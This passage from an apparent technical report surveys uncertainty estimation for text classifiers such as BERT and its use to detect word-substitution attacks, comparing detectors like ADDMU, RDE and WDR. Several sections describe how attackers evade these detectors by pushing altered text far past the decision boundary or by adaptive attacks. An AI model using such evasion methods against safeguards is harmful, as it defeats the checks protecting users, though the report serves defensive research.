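Under dropout, a prediction varies more between passes when it depends on only a few units. Suppose a network's score for spam is 2.0 higher than its score for non-spam, which gives spam a probability of 88%. If one unit accounts for the whole difference, 10% dropout removes it in one pass out of ten, and the probability in that pass is 50%. If ten units contribute 0.2 each, a typical pass drops one of them and the probability falls only to 86%. These figures ignore a small rescaling that dropout applies to the remaining units.

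Gal and Ghahramani (2016) linked dropout to Bayesian averaging. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) summarise the link: keeping dropout on during prediction is formally equivalent to approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a type of Bayesian model. The method needs no extra training or memory, but every pass takes as much computation as an ordinary prediction. Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, have dropout in many layers. In earlier tests, standard Monte Carlo dropout beat plain softmax confidence only when all of those layers were active, so the whole network has to run again for each pass.

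### Deep ensembles

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, are the ensembles of separately trained networks described earlier in this report as a defence. The members should agree on texts like those they trained on and disagree on other texts, because the training data did not determine their answers there.

Disagreement also depends on choices that have little to do with the text. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on all the data. Other researchers give each member a different random sample, which increases disagreement. Heiss and colleagues add that the learning rate, batch size and dropout rate also affect disagreement, and that developers usually set them without considering this. Raw disagreement may therefore be useful for ranking texts by uncertainty even when it is too large or too small overall.

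### Laplace and low-rank methods

A Laplace approximation builds a distribution around the parameter values of a single trained network. Near those values, the loss summed over the training data is roughly a parabola. With one parameter and a curvature of h, the approximate posterior is a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√h. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5, so the data determine the parameter more precisely when the curvature is higher.

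With many parameters, the method also needs the curvature for every pair. BERT's 110 million parameters would require a table with about 10¹⁶ entries, and larger language models are far worse. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a language model, makes the problem smaller. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

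For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 65,536 entries, 256 times fewer. Bayesian versions place the distribution only over these entries.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the Laplace approximation to such corrections in all layers after ordinary fine-tuning, without changing the fine-tuned weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds random noise to a finished correction and searches for the most noise that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. BLoB instead learns a mean and a variance for each entry of A during fine-tuning.

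### Measuring distance instead

One family of methods avoids repeated predictions by checking whether a text resembles the training texts. The Mahalanobis distance uses h, the list of numbers that the network computes shortly before the class scores:

u = min over k of (h − μₖ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

μₖ is the average of h over the training texts of class k, and V records how widely h varies in each direction. A text that lies 1 unit from the nearest class average scores (1/2)² = 0.25 if the training texts have a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, but (1/0.5)² = 4 if they have one of 0.5. Vazhentsev and colleagues also divide the weights of a layer in the classification head by the most that the layer can stretch any input, so that distances in h better reflect differences between texts.

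| Method | Extra work before use | Extra work for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | None |
| Temperature scaling | Fitting one number | Almost none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | One full pass per sample |
| Deep ensemble | Training every member | One pass per member |
| Laplace on low-rank corrections | Calculating curvature after fine-tuning | Usually one pass per sample |
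| Mahalanobis distance | Calculating the class averages and V | One distance calculation per class |

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy turns a set of class probabilities into a single measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. For two classes, entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both have 0.5. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, H(p̄), and measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the separate predictions estimates data uncertainty. The difference between the two is the mutual information, an estimate of model uncertainty:

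I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Two texts each have an average spam probability of 0.5. For the first, every pass gives 0.5, so the text is equally ambiguous in all of them. Predictive entropy and the entropy of each pass are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0.

For the other text, half of the passes give 0.99 and half give 0.01. Predictive entropy is again 1 bit, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.08 bits:

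−(0.99 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 × log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08

The mutual information is about 0.92 bits, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The averaged probability alone could not separate these cases.

Some researchers dispute that mutual information measures ignorance properly. If the probabilities from the passes were spread evenly between 0 and 1, predictive entropy would still be 1 bit, but mutual information would be only about 0.28 bits. An even spread arguably shows less knowledge than a split between 0.99 and 0.01, yet its mutual information is lower. Heiss and colleagues agree but consider the problem minor in practice. Far from their training data, many networks give probabilities close to 0 or 1 only because their scores keep growing, so a sharp split doesn't prove that the text is unambiguous. Heiss and colleagues suggest treating both an even spread and a sharp split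 as high model uncertainty.

Splitting uncertainty into two kinds also assumes that the models can represent the right answer. If they are all too simple for the task, they may all assign equal probability to each class, and the formula will count their shared failure as ambiguity in the text.

Still, the estimates behave roughly as they should. Heiss and colleagues found that when training sets were ten times as large, estimated model uncertainty fell substantially on all six text datasets for their 50-member ensembles and on five of the six for their 5-member ensembles. Estimated data uncertainty did not fall consistently.

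### Letting the classifier abstain

In selective classification, a model abstains when its uncertainty score crosses a threshold. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines two measures for this setting. Coverage is the share of texts on which the model makes a prediction, and selective risk is the average loss on those texts, which is the error rate if every mistake counts as 1.

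Suppose a classifier gets two of ten texts wrong, and these two have the highest uncertainty. If it abstains on them, coverage is 80% and risk falls from 20% to zero. If one of the errors had low uncertainty, abstaining on the two least certain texts would leave one error among eight, a risk of 12.5%. An uncertainty score unrelated to errors would leave risk at 20% on average at any coverage. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it means a better ranking.

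Other researchers plot accuracy against the share of texts rejected. Some count only the remaining texts, while others assume that a person labels every rejected text correctly, which raises the curve even if the uncertainty score is useless. Vazhentsev and colleagues make this assumption when testing a classifier that judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. The classifier alone was 88.4% accurate. With correct labels assumed for the 20% of cases that Monte Carlo dropout marked as least certain, combined accuracy was 96.0%. Rejecting the same share by softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation, gave 94.7%, and rejecting cases at random would have given about 90.7%. Dropout therefore improved on softmax confidence by 1.3 points, out of a total gain of 7.6.

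A classifier can also decide when to abstain using a robustness score, which measures how far its probabilities could be off before the predicted class changed. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) compared this score with uncertainty. Neither was consistently better, and a weighted mixture of the two rankings was usually the best or close to it. On one solar-flare dataset, average accuracy over all rejection rates was 86.0% with entropy, 86.9% with the robustness score and 88.4% with the mixture. These experiments used a simple classifier on tabular data, so the mixture still needs testing on text.

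### When cheap methods match costly ones

Vazhentsev and colleagues made one of the fullest comparisons on ordinary text. They trained ELECTRA, a 110-million-parameter relative of BERT, six times for each of four tasks: recognising paraphrases, classifying sentences from film reviews after training on a tenth of the data, judging whether sentences are grammatical, and finding names of people, places and organisations. The table shows the area under their version of the risk-coverage curve. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a column.

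| Method | Paraphrases | Film reviews | Grammar | Names, word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
| Softmax, with a penalty on confident errors in training | 14.6 | 14.6 | 57.0 | 6.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, averaged confidence | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged confidence | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised layer | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |

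On the three classification tasks, the Mahalanobis distance matched or beat the methods that need many passes, and results with DeBERTa led to the same conclusion. For finding names, however, only the deep ensemble clearly improved on softmax confidence. The penalty on confident errors also helped on two tasks without adding computation at prediction time, but it worsened the ranking on the grammar task.

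Softmax confidence was both weaker and less consistent. Its result on paraphrases had a standard deviation of 8.1 over the six runs, compared with 2.1 for Monte Carlo dropout. A compute-heavy method can also do badly if its uncertainty score is poorly chosen. When Vazhentsev and colleagues scored the ensemble by the variance of its probabilities, which ignores data uncertainty, its result on paraphrases worsened from 13.0 to 20.7.

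Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) found in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* that Monte Carlo dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but a single softmax pass was competitive, and sometimes better, with much less computation. Softmax confidence is therefore a sensible starting point, though a developer should check how well it ranks predictions on the actual task before relying on it.

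Newer comparisons don't give dropout a clear advantage either. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tested several methods on text with BERT. A deep ensemble did best overall, while Monte Carlo dropout improved only the detection of texts from a different source. The ensemble consisted of three classifiers on top of one shared BERT, so some of an ensemble's benefit may be available without training several complete networks.

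Samplawski and colleagues tested larger language models, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In the usual tests, temperature scaling was often competitive with the Bayesian methods TFB and BLoB, partly because the models had little left to learn from fine-tuning. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the Bayesian methods were doing little more than compute-heavy calibration. On Winogrande, a set of questions about what a word in a sentence refers to, the results of all the methods converged as the training set grew.

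Winogrande also shows why fine-tuned models need calibration. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but average loss also rose, from 1.66 to 2.61, because the model was much more confident in its remaining errors.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their method lowers ECE by up to 84% with about 1.2 times the usual fine-tuning compute. That figure is the best result among many tests, and temperature scaling also lowers ECE with almost no extra compute. The method would justify its extra compute only if it also ranked errors better or stayed calibrated on new kinds of text.

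Asking a large language model how sure it is worked badly in *MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports about faulty medical devices in which each report can have several labels. Fine-tuned models were the most reliable at deciding which reports to pass to a human reviewer. Current models that reason before answering did not produce meaningful uncertainty estimates.

### Calibrating disagreement separately

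An ensemble can have too little disagreement and too much data uncertainty at the same time. A single temperature can't correct both, because it raises or lowers total uncertainty. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, uses two numbers:

p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ fₘ] / c₁ )

Here fₘ is the list of scores from member m, and f̄ is the average of these lists. c₁ works as a temperature. c₂ moves the members' scores further from their average if it is above 1 and closer if it is below 1. JUCAL tries a grid of pairs of c₁ and c₂ and keeps the pair with the lowest average loss on labelled texts.

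For example, suppose two ensemble members give spam leads of 1 and 3 for one message, so the average spam probability is 84%. For a second message, both give a lead of 1.6, so the average is 83%. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, JUCAL changes the first message's leads to 0 and 4, which lowers its average to 74%. The second message stays at 83% because its members agree, so it now ranks as more likely to be spam than the first. With two classes, applying a single temperature to the averaged probabilities cannot reverse the order in this way.

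Heiss and colleagues tested this on existing predictions from fine-tuned language models with 17 to 770 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They built ensembles with 5 and 50 members by repeatedly adding whichever model lowered the loss most. The table shows the average loss after training on the full datasets, where lower is better. DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries, and SetFit is a dataset with three classes.

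| Dataset | 5 members, temperature | 5 members, JUCAL | 50 members, temperature | 50 members, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| AG News | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| SST2 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| SetFit | 0.543 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.497 |
| Tweets | 0.501 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.468 |
| IMDB | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.098 |

JUCAL had a lower loss than temperature scaling in every row and usually improved the ranking too. With 50 members on AG News, the error rate averaged over all rejection rates was 1.90% both before and after temperature scaling, and 1.65% with JUCAL. On SetFit, this average fell from 9.8% to 7.6%. With 5 members on IMDB, it did not improve. Some of the improvement may come from applying a temperature to each member before averaging, which was the second-best method overall.

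Heiss and colleagues emphasise that an ensemble of 5 models with JUCAL can beat one of 50 with temperature scaling, while needing a tenth of the compute to run. The smaller ensemble had the lower average loss on four of the six full datasets, but on only one of six when the models had trained on a tenth of the data. A small ensemble is therefore a safer substitute when training data are plentiful.

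Fitting the two numbers took at most about 13 minutes on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the original collection of models took 3,800 hours on graphics processors. JUCAL therefore takes little computing time only for a developer who already has an ensemble. It also needs labelled texts for the fit, and these experiments used at least 5,000 per dataset. Heiss and colleagues call their paper preliminary and have not yet tested the method on chatbots.

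## Using uncertainty to flag attacked text

Uncertainty scores that help an operator find likely mistakes could also help find attacks. A word-substitution attack stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so the altered text usually lies just past the boundary between two classes, where the model should be unsure. In the earlier spam example, the change that flipped the prediction left the spam probability at 47.5%, so the filter called the message legitimate with only 52.5% confidence. A detector that flags low-confidence texts would catch it.

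### Attacks that continue past the boundary

An attacker can avoid this detector by continuing to change the text after it crosses the decision boundary. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) let attacks continue until the classifier gave the wrong class a probability of at least 90%, and called the results far-boundary examples. In one sports item, replacing "rock" with "trembles" changed the prediction to the wrong class with 57% confidence. Also replacing "still" with "again" raised that confidence to 95%.

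They chose the threshold so that altered texts would have about the same average confidence as ordinary ones. Continuing past the decision boundary to reach this threshold had only small drawbacks for the attacker. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 95.1% when it stopped at the boundary and 94.8% when it continued, while the average number of queries rose from 95 to 108. Across three attacks on SST2, people's average rating of how well the altered texts kept their meaning fell from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5.

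### How ADDMU combines two signals

ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues propose, looks for signs of doubt that survive when confidence is high. It scores each text in four steps:

1. Classify the text ten times with dropout on, switching off 20% of the units each time. The variance of each class's probability over the passes, averaged over the classes, is the model uncertainty.
2. Turn dropout off and classify 100 copies of the text in which blank markers replace 10% to 40% of the words. The average probability that these copies take away from the originally predicted class is what Yin and colleagues call data uncertainty.
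3. Convert each score to a p-value, the share of ordinary reference texts that score at least as high.
4. Add the logarithms of the two p-values, and flag the text if the sum is low enough.

For the second step, suppose the classifier labels a review favourable, and four copies with hidden words give "favourable" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The score is the average of 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which is 0.4. As in RanMASK, hiding words is meant to undo the attack. In ADDMU, "data uncertainty" therefore measures how easily the prediction changes when words are hidden, whereas the term usually refers to ambiguity in the text itself.

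The p-values put both scores on the same scale. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying them, so a message with two fairly unusual scores can look more suspicious than one with a single very unusual score. If 5% of reference texts have model uncertainty at least as high as a message's, and 4% have data uncertainty at least as high, the product of its p-values is 0.002. A message with p-values of 0.01 and 0.60 is less suspicious because its product is 0.006. If the two scores were independent, about 1.4% of ordinary texts would have a product of 0.002 or lower.

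Yin and colleagues also average the model uncertainty over ten masked copies, so a full check takes about 200 passes through the network. The detector doesn't need to be trained on attacked texts, but they used 100 to tune its settings.

### Measuring how unusual a text is

A much faster kind of detector checks whether a text resembles the training data. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) built one called robust density estimation (RDE) in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. RDE takes the numbers the network computes shortly before its class scores and fits a bell-shaped distribution to those of each class's training texts. It then flags texts whose numbers fall where the density is low. This is close to using the Mahalanobis distance, because the density falls as that distance grows.

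Fitting the distribution is difficult because BERT produces 768 numbers per text, many of them nearly redundant. In some directions the training texts vary so little that tiny numerical errors have a large effect on the distance. RDE first compresses the 768 numbers to 100 with kernel PCA. It then looks for the most tightly clustered subset, slightly over half of the training texts, and calculates the average and spread from that subset so that a few odd texts can't distort them. Fitting takes about 25 seconds, and each new text needs only one pass through the network.

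Both steps raised AUROC. For BERT on SST2 under the TextFooler attack, it was 0.798 with a plain fit, 0.863 with compression and 0.877 with the full method. RDE had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and network. It did much better on long texts, with an AUROC of 0.977 on IMDB under TextFooler.

Under the PWWS attack on SST2, RDE caught 54% of the altered texts at a 10% false-positive rate, while a simpler test, FGWS, caught 80%. FGWS replaces rare words with common ones and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. This works because synonym attacks often introduce rare words, so FGWS does worse against attacks that choose more natural replacements.

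### Detection near and far from the boundary

Yin and colleagues compared ADDMU with RDE and with a test of softmax confidence alone. The table shows the share of TextFooler's altered texts that each detector caught on BERT while flagging at most 10% of ordinary texts. "Near" attacks stop at the decision boundary, and "far" attacks continue past it. Yelp contains restaurant reviews, and SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. The far-boundary threshold for SNLI was 70%.

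| Dataset | Confidence, near | Confidence, far | RDE, near | RDE, far | ADDMU, near | ADDMU, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 64.0% | 31.2% | 62.9% | 31.9% | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| AG News | 95.2% | 82.0% | 96.0% | 71.9% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Yelp | 73.9% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 31.5% | 78.7% | 72.8% |
| SNLI | 56.7% | 26.8% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 68.9% | 53.6% |

For attacks that stop at the boundary, ADDMU's advantage over plain confidence is small except on SNLI, and hardly worth 200 passes per text. Its value lies in the far-boundary results, where the other two detectors lost more than half of their catches in several cases. (Yin and colleagues also report 59.4% instead of 62.0% for ADDMU on SST2 in a second table.)

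On SST2, RDE caught 32% of far-boundary altered texts at a 10% false-positive rate, while random flagging at that rate would catch only 10%. Its AUROC was 0.815. Yin and colleagues describe RDE's far-boundary performance as worse than random guessing, which is too harsh, because they compare F1 scores with a random guesser that flags half of all texts.

Yoo and colleagues had already tested RDE against a similar attacker and found a milder effect. On IMDB, AUROC under TextFooler fell from 0.977 to 0.947 with BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 with RoBERTa. They recovered part of the loss by briefly retraining the classifier on 80 altered texts that the detector had caught earlier. The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement between the two papers. On Yelp, Yin and colleagues saw RDE's AUROC fall only from 0.896 to 0.827, while the share of altered texts it caught at a 10% false-positive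 rate fell from 72% to 32%.

A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for many uses. The mail server in the earlier example would get 10,000 false alarms a day. If 1,000 altered messages also arrived and ADDMU caught 671 of them, the same rate as in its SST2 results for attacks that stop at the boundary, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

Some apparent misses are not failures, however, because the attack changed the text's actual sentiment. One attack on SST2 changed "bright sheen" to "bad sheen", which makes the review negative for a human reader too. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel texts altered by BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT. The sentiment had changed in 60% of the texts that ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. Excluding texts whose sentiment changed raises ADDMU's detection rate for this attack from 46% to about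 65%.

Which score worked better depended on the task. On AG News under TextFooler, data uncertainty alone caught 98.9% and model uncertainty alone caught 82.0%. On SNLI, model uncertainty did better, and for far-boundary examples it caught 60.2% alone, compared with 53.6% for the two scores combined. A likely reason is that the attacked sentences in SNLI have only about eight words, so hiding one word can change the meaning.

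Uncertainty scores can also help choose examples for adversarial training. Yin and colleagues retrained BERT on 2,799 altered texts with high model uncertainty and low data uncertainty, which lowered TextFooler's success rate on SST2 from 94.3% to 85.1%. Using all 11,199 altered texts lowered it only to 87.4%.

### Dropout as an alarm

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) had proposed dropout as an attack detector for images several years earlier, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They measured how much an image classifier's predictions varied over 50 dropout passes, added a density score like RDE's, and trained a simple model on attacked images to combine the two. The detector's AUROC over several attacks was 0.926 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.855 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

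Their own results already showed that dropout uncertainty can miss attacks that go far past the decision boundary. When an attack on CIFAR-10 stopped at the boundary, 83.4% of the altered images had higher dropout uncertainty than the originals, but only 4.0% did when the attack continued well past it. The density score still worked on the images far past the boundary, where 98.8% had a lower density than the originals, so the combined detector caught most of them.

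Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then tested ten detectors, including both of these scores, with a stronger attack. The dropout alarm caught 75% of altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it. It still caught 60% in their first attempt at an adaptive attack, but their second attempt succeeded 98% of the time. An attacker without access to the trained network could also evade the alarm by practising on a similar network.

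Still, dropout did better than the other nine detectors, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. The adaptive attack had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as an attack on an undefended classifier, although people still couldn't see the difference. On MNIST, the changes were nearly large enough for people to notice. Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

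The density score failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker who didn't know about it. About 80% of the altered images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% of images under an attack from the same family, but their attack limited the number of changed pixels, while Carlini and Wagner's limited the total size of the change. A detector's success can evidently depend on details of the attack its designers chose to test.

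Researchers have repeated only parts of this on text. ADDMU's model uncertainty is essentially the dropout detector applied to BERT, and it held up better against far-boundary attacks than the image version did. On SST2 it caught 51.9% of near-boundary examples and 54.4% of far-boundary ones. One possible reason for the difference from images is that an image attack can keep changing the input in any direction, while a text attack must use real words and, in these tests, stopped once it reached the confidence threshold.

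The far-boundary attack isn't a full adaptive test, though, because it aims for high confidence and ignores ADDMU's two scores. Experience with images suggests that an attacker who took those scores into account would do better. But such an attack may be easier to notice in text, where even a few extra word changes can be visible. Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against something closer to an adaptive attack. An attacker with full access to the model could evade RDE, but the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the originals, so people or other detectors could notice them.

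Distance-based detectors have also had mixed results on text. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, adapted a method for images to measure how a text's nearest neighbours are spaced in each of BERT's twelve layers. They reported that it detected several kinds of attack on IMDB better than earlier methods, but Yin and colleagues found that the same measure worked poorly on text. The difference may be because Liu and colleagues trained their detector on examples of the attack it had to recognise, which an operator facing an unknown attack couldn't do.

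### Whether Bayesian networks resist attacks

Dropout is a rough approximation to Bayesian averaging, so a more exact method might resist attacks better. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Natural images fill only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. With enough data and a large enough network, every network in the posterior fits the images on that surface, so small changes along it don't raise the loss.

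The training data don't determine how the loss changes away from the surface. It may rise in some direction for one network and fall for another, and under the assumptions of Carbone and colleagues these slopes cancel out:

E over θ of [ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) ] = 0

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input x, and the average is over the posterior. If two equally likely networks had slopes of 3 and −3 in some direction, the average would be zero, so an attacker following the average gradient would have no direction to go in. Carbone and colleagues also trained Bayesian networks on MNIST and on small images of clothing, and found them accurate and robust to gradient attacks.

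Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, reached the opposite conclusion about trained networks. They attacked image classifiers built with several Bayesian methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that many researchers treat as the best available approximation to the posterior. Fairly simple attacks caused wrong predictions and evaded the detectors based on uncertainty. They also argued that errors in earlier experiments had made Bayesian networks look more robust than they were.

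The later attacks are compatible with the theorem, which assumes unlimited data, an extremely large network and an exact average over the posterior. No trained network satisfies all three. Also, even if the gradient is zero at an input, the prediction may still change a short distance away. The two papers do conflict on whether real Bayesian networks come close enough to these conditions to benefit, and the later evidence suggests that these networks don't.

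The theorem would offer limited protection for text even if its assumptions held, because swapping a word changes the embedding in a discrete jump rather than by a tiny amount, and attacks such as TextFooler don't use gradients.

### Why robustness and uncertainty can come apart

Two predictions can be equally uncertain, but one can be much more fragile. One robustness score that Detavernier and De Bock tested mixes the learned distribution with a share ε of any other distribution and finds the smallest ε that can change the prediction.

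Suppose a classifier has learned that 9% of all cases have a certain set of features and belong to class A, while 1% have the same features and belong to class B. It predicts A with 90% confidence. If P(A) and P(B) are these two shares, the prediction changes at

ε = (P(A) − P(B)) / (1 + P(A) − P(B)) = 0.08 / 1.08 ≈ 0.074

For a rarer set of features, the shares might be 0.09% and 0.01%. Confidence is again 90%, but ε is only 0.0008, so a much smaller error in what the classifier learned could overturn the prediction.

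In Detavernier and De Bock's fitted mixture of the two scores, the weight on uncertainty ranged from 19% to 100% across datasets. They explicitly distinguish this kind of robustness from resistance to attacks, but the same reasoning helps explain a gap in adversarial training, whose objective doesn't require the remaining mistakes to have high uncertainty.

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (July 2026), Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt measured the consequences on images. They trained two types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They compared six existing kinds of adversarial training with a new one, using the same training budget, four ways of varying the training images and three random starts. They then tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

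Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all images that the network both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible coverage, so lower is better. A network with an error rate of e cannot score below e²/2, even if it ranks its predictions perfectly, because at full coverage it has to accept its mistakes. The table compares this minimum with the reported values for attacked CIFAR-10 images, using the larger network and the basic image variations. AUGRC is multiplied by 100.

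| Training method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | Lowest possible AUGRC | Excess from poor ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.63% | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| TRADES | 52.92% | 12.82 | 11.08 | 1.74 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.85% | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| EV-AT, the new method | 55.38% | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

TRADES, which trains the network to give similar probabilities for an image and its attacked version, is the clearest case of a classifier that is more accurate but abstains less reliably. It raised accuracy by 1.3 points but also raised AUGRC (higher is worse). TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, two later methods of the same kind, lowered AUGRC because they made fewer mistakes. They still ranked predictions by uncertainty less well than standard adversarial training, with more than twice its excess AUGRC.

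Sournac and colleagues also average AUGRC over attacked and unaltered images. By that measure, IKL-AT was slightly worse than standard adversarial training, at 8.00 compared with 7.85, despite higher average accuracy. With IKL-AT, AUGRC rose from about 3.2 to 4.2 on unaltered images but fell from about 12.5 to 11.8 on attacked images.

Poor ranking limits how much work an operator can leave to the network. With another way of varying the training images and a 5% limit on risk, networks trained with TRADES-AWP could accept only 26% of attacked images, and those trained with IKL-AT only 23%.

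Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) has the network output an amount of evidence for each class instead of ordinary scores. It adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total to get probabilities. With two classes, evidence of 8 and 0 gives 9/10, or 90%, while evidence of 0.8 and 0 gives 1.8/2.8, or 64%, so weak evidence produces low confidence. During training, a simulated attacker looks for the change that most distorts the evidence, and the network learns to keep the evidence stable.

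EV-AT averaged 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.5 across the four ways of varying the images and across attacked and unaltered images. TRADES-AWP, the best existing method by these measures, averaged 70.3% and 7.7. But in the table above, EV-AT's ranking under attack is no better than standard adversarial training's, so its lower AUGRC there comes from making fewer mistakes. Sournac and colleagues tested only images. Researchers who test adversarial training on text could check for the same problem with little extra work, since they already have the attacked texts and the classifier's probabilities.

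## Detecting attacked text from the importance of its words

Uncertainty scores describe a whole text. A detector can also examine individual words, because a word-substitution attack changes as few of them as it can. Those few words must outweigh the rest of the text, including words that still point to the correct class, so hiding one of them often restores the original prediction. In an ordinary text, several words usually support the prediction, so hiding any one of them does not change it.

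### Hiding each word in turn

Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, turned this idea into a detector called Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). It replaces one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and calculates

WDR(w) = zₚ(text without w) − max over k ≠ p of zₖ(text without w)

Here p is the classifier's predicted class for the full text, and z is a class score before the softmax function. The result is the score of p minus the highest score of any other class when the word is hidden. A negative value means that hiding the word changes the prediction.

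Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "dull plot, weak acting" as unfavourable. An attacker replaces "dull" with "muted", and the prediction changes to favourable. The invented numbers below show how far the predicted class leads in each case.

| Hidden word | Original, predicted unfavourable | Altered, predicted favourable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| "dull" or "muted" | 2.2 | −2.2 |
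| "plot" | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| "weak" | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| "acting" | 3.8 | 1.1 |

Hiding the first word makes the two texts identical, so the classifier labels both unfavourable with a lead of 2.2. The class it had originally predicted for the altered text therefore has a lead of −2.2. Hiding "weak" strengthens that wrong prediction, because "weak" is evidence against it.

WDR then sorts the values for each text, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and passes it to a trained detector. Mosca and colleagues tried six kinds of detector, which performed about equally well, and chose XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They trained it on 1,500 ordinary texts and 1,500 altered ones. The sorted list contains no words and doesn't depend on the number of classes, so one detector can work with several classifiers and tasks.

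They tested it on IMDB, Yelp, AG News and Rotten Tomatoes with four word-substitution attacks: PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and a genetic attack called IGA. The table compares the F1 scores of WDR and FGWS, the test that replaces rare words with common ones. The WDR detector was trained only on IMDB reviews that PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT.

| Test on DistilBERT | WDR | FGWS |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS (as in training) | 92.1% | 89.5% |
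| IMDB, TextFooler | 94.2% | 86.0% |
| IMDB, BAE | 88.0% | 65.6% |
| AG News, PWWS | 93.1% | 89.5% |
| AG News, BAE | 81.0% | 55.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5% | 29.4% |

WDR transferred well to attacks it had not seen in training, and FGWS beat it in only five of 28 tests. Its weak results were on Rotten Tomatoes, where the reviews are short. In a short review, one genuine word may decide the prediction, so hiding it has the same effect as hiding an attacker's word. WDR still detected 85% of the Rotten Tomatoes texts altered by PWWS, so most of the drop in performance must come from false alarms.

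False alarms are a problem on long texts too. On IMDB, the detector caught 95.2% of altered reviews and flagged 10.5% of ordinary ones. At those rates, the mail server from the earlier example would get about 11,500 alarms a day, and 8% of them would be correct.

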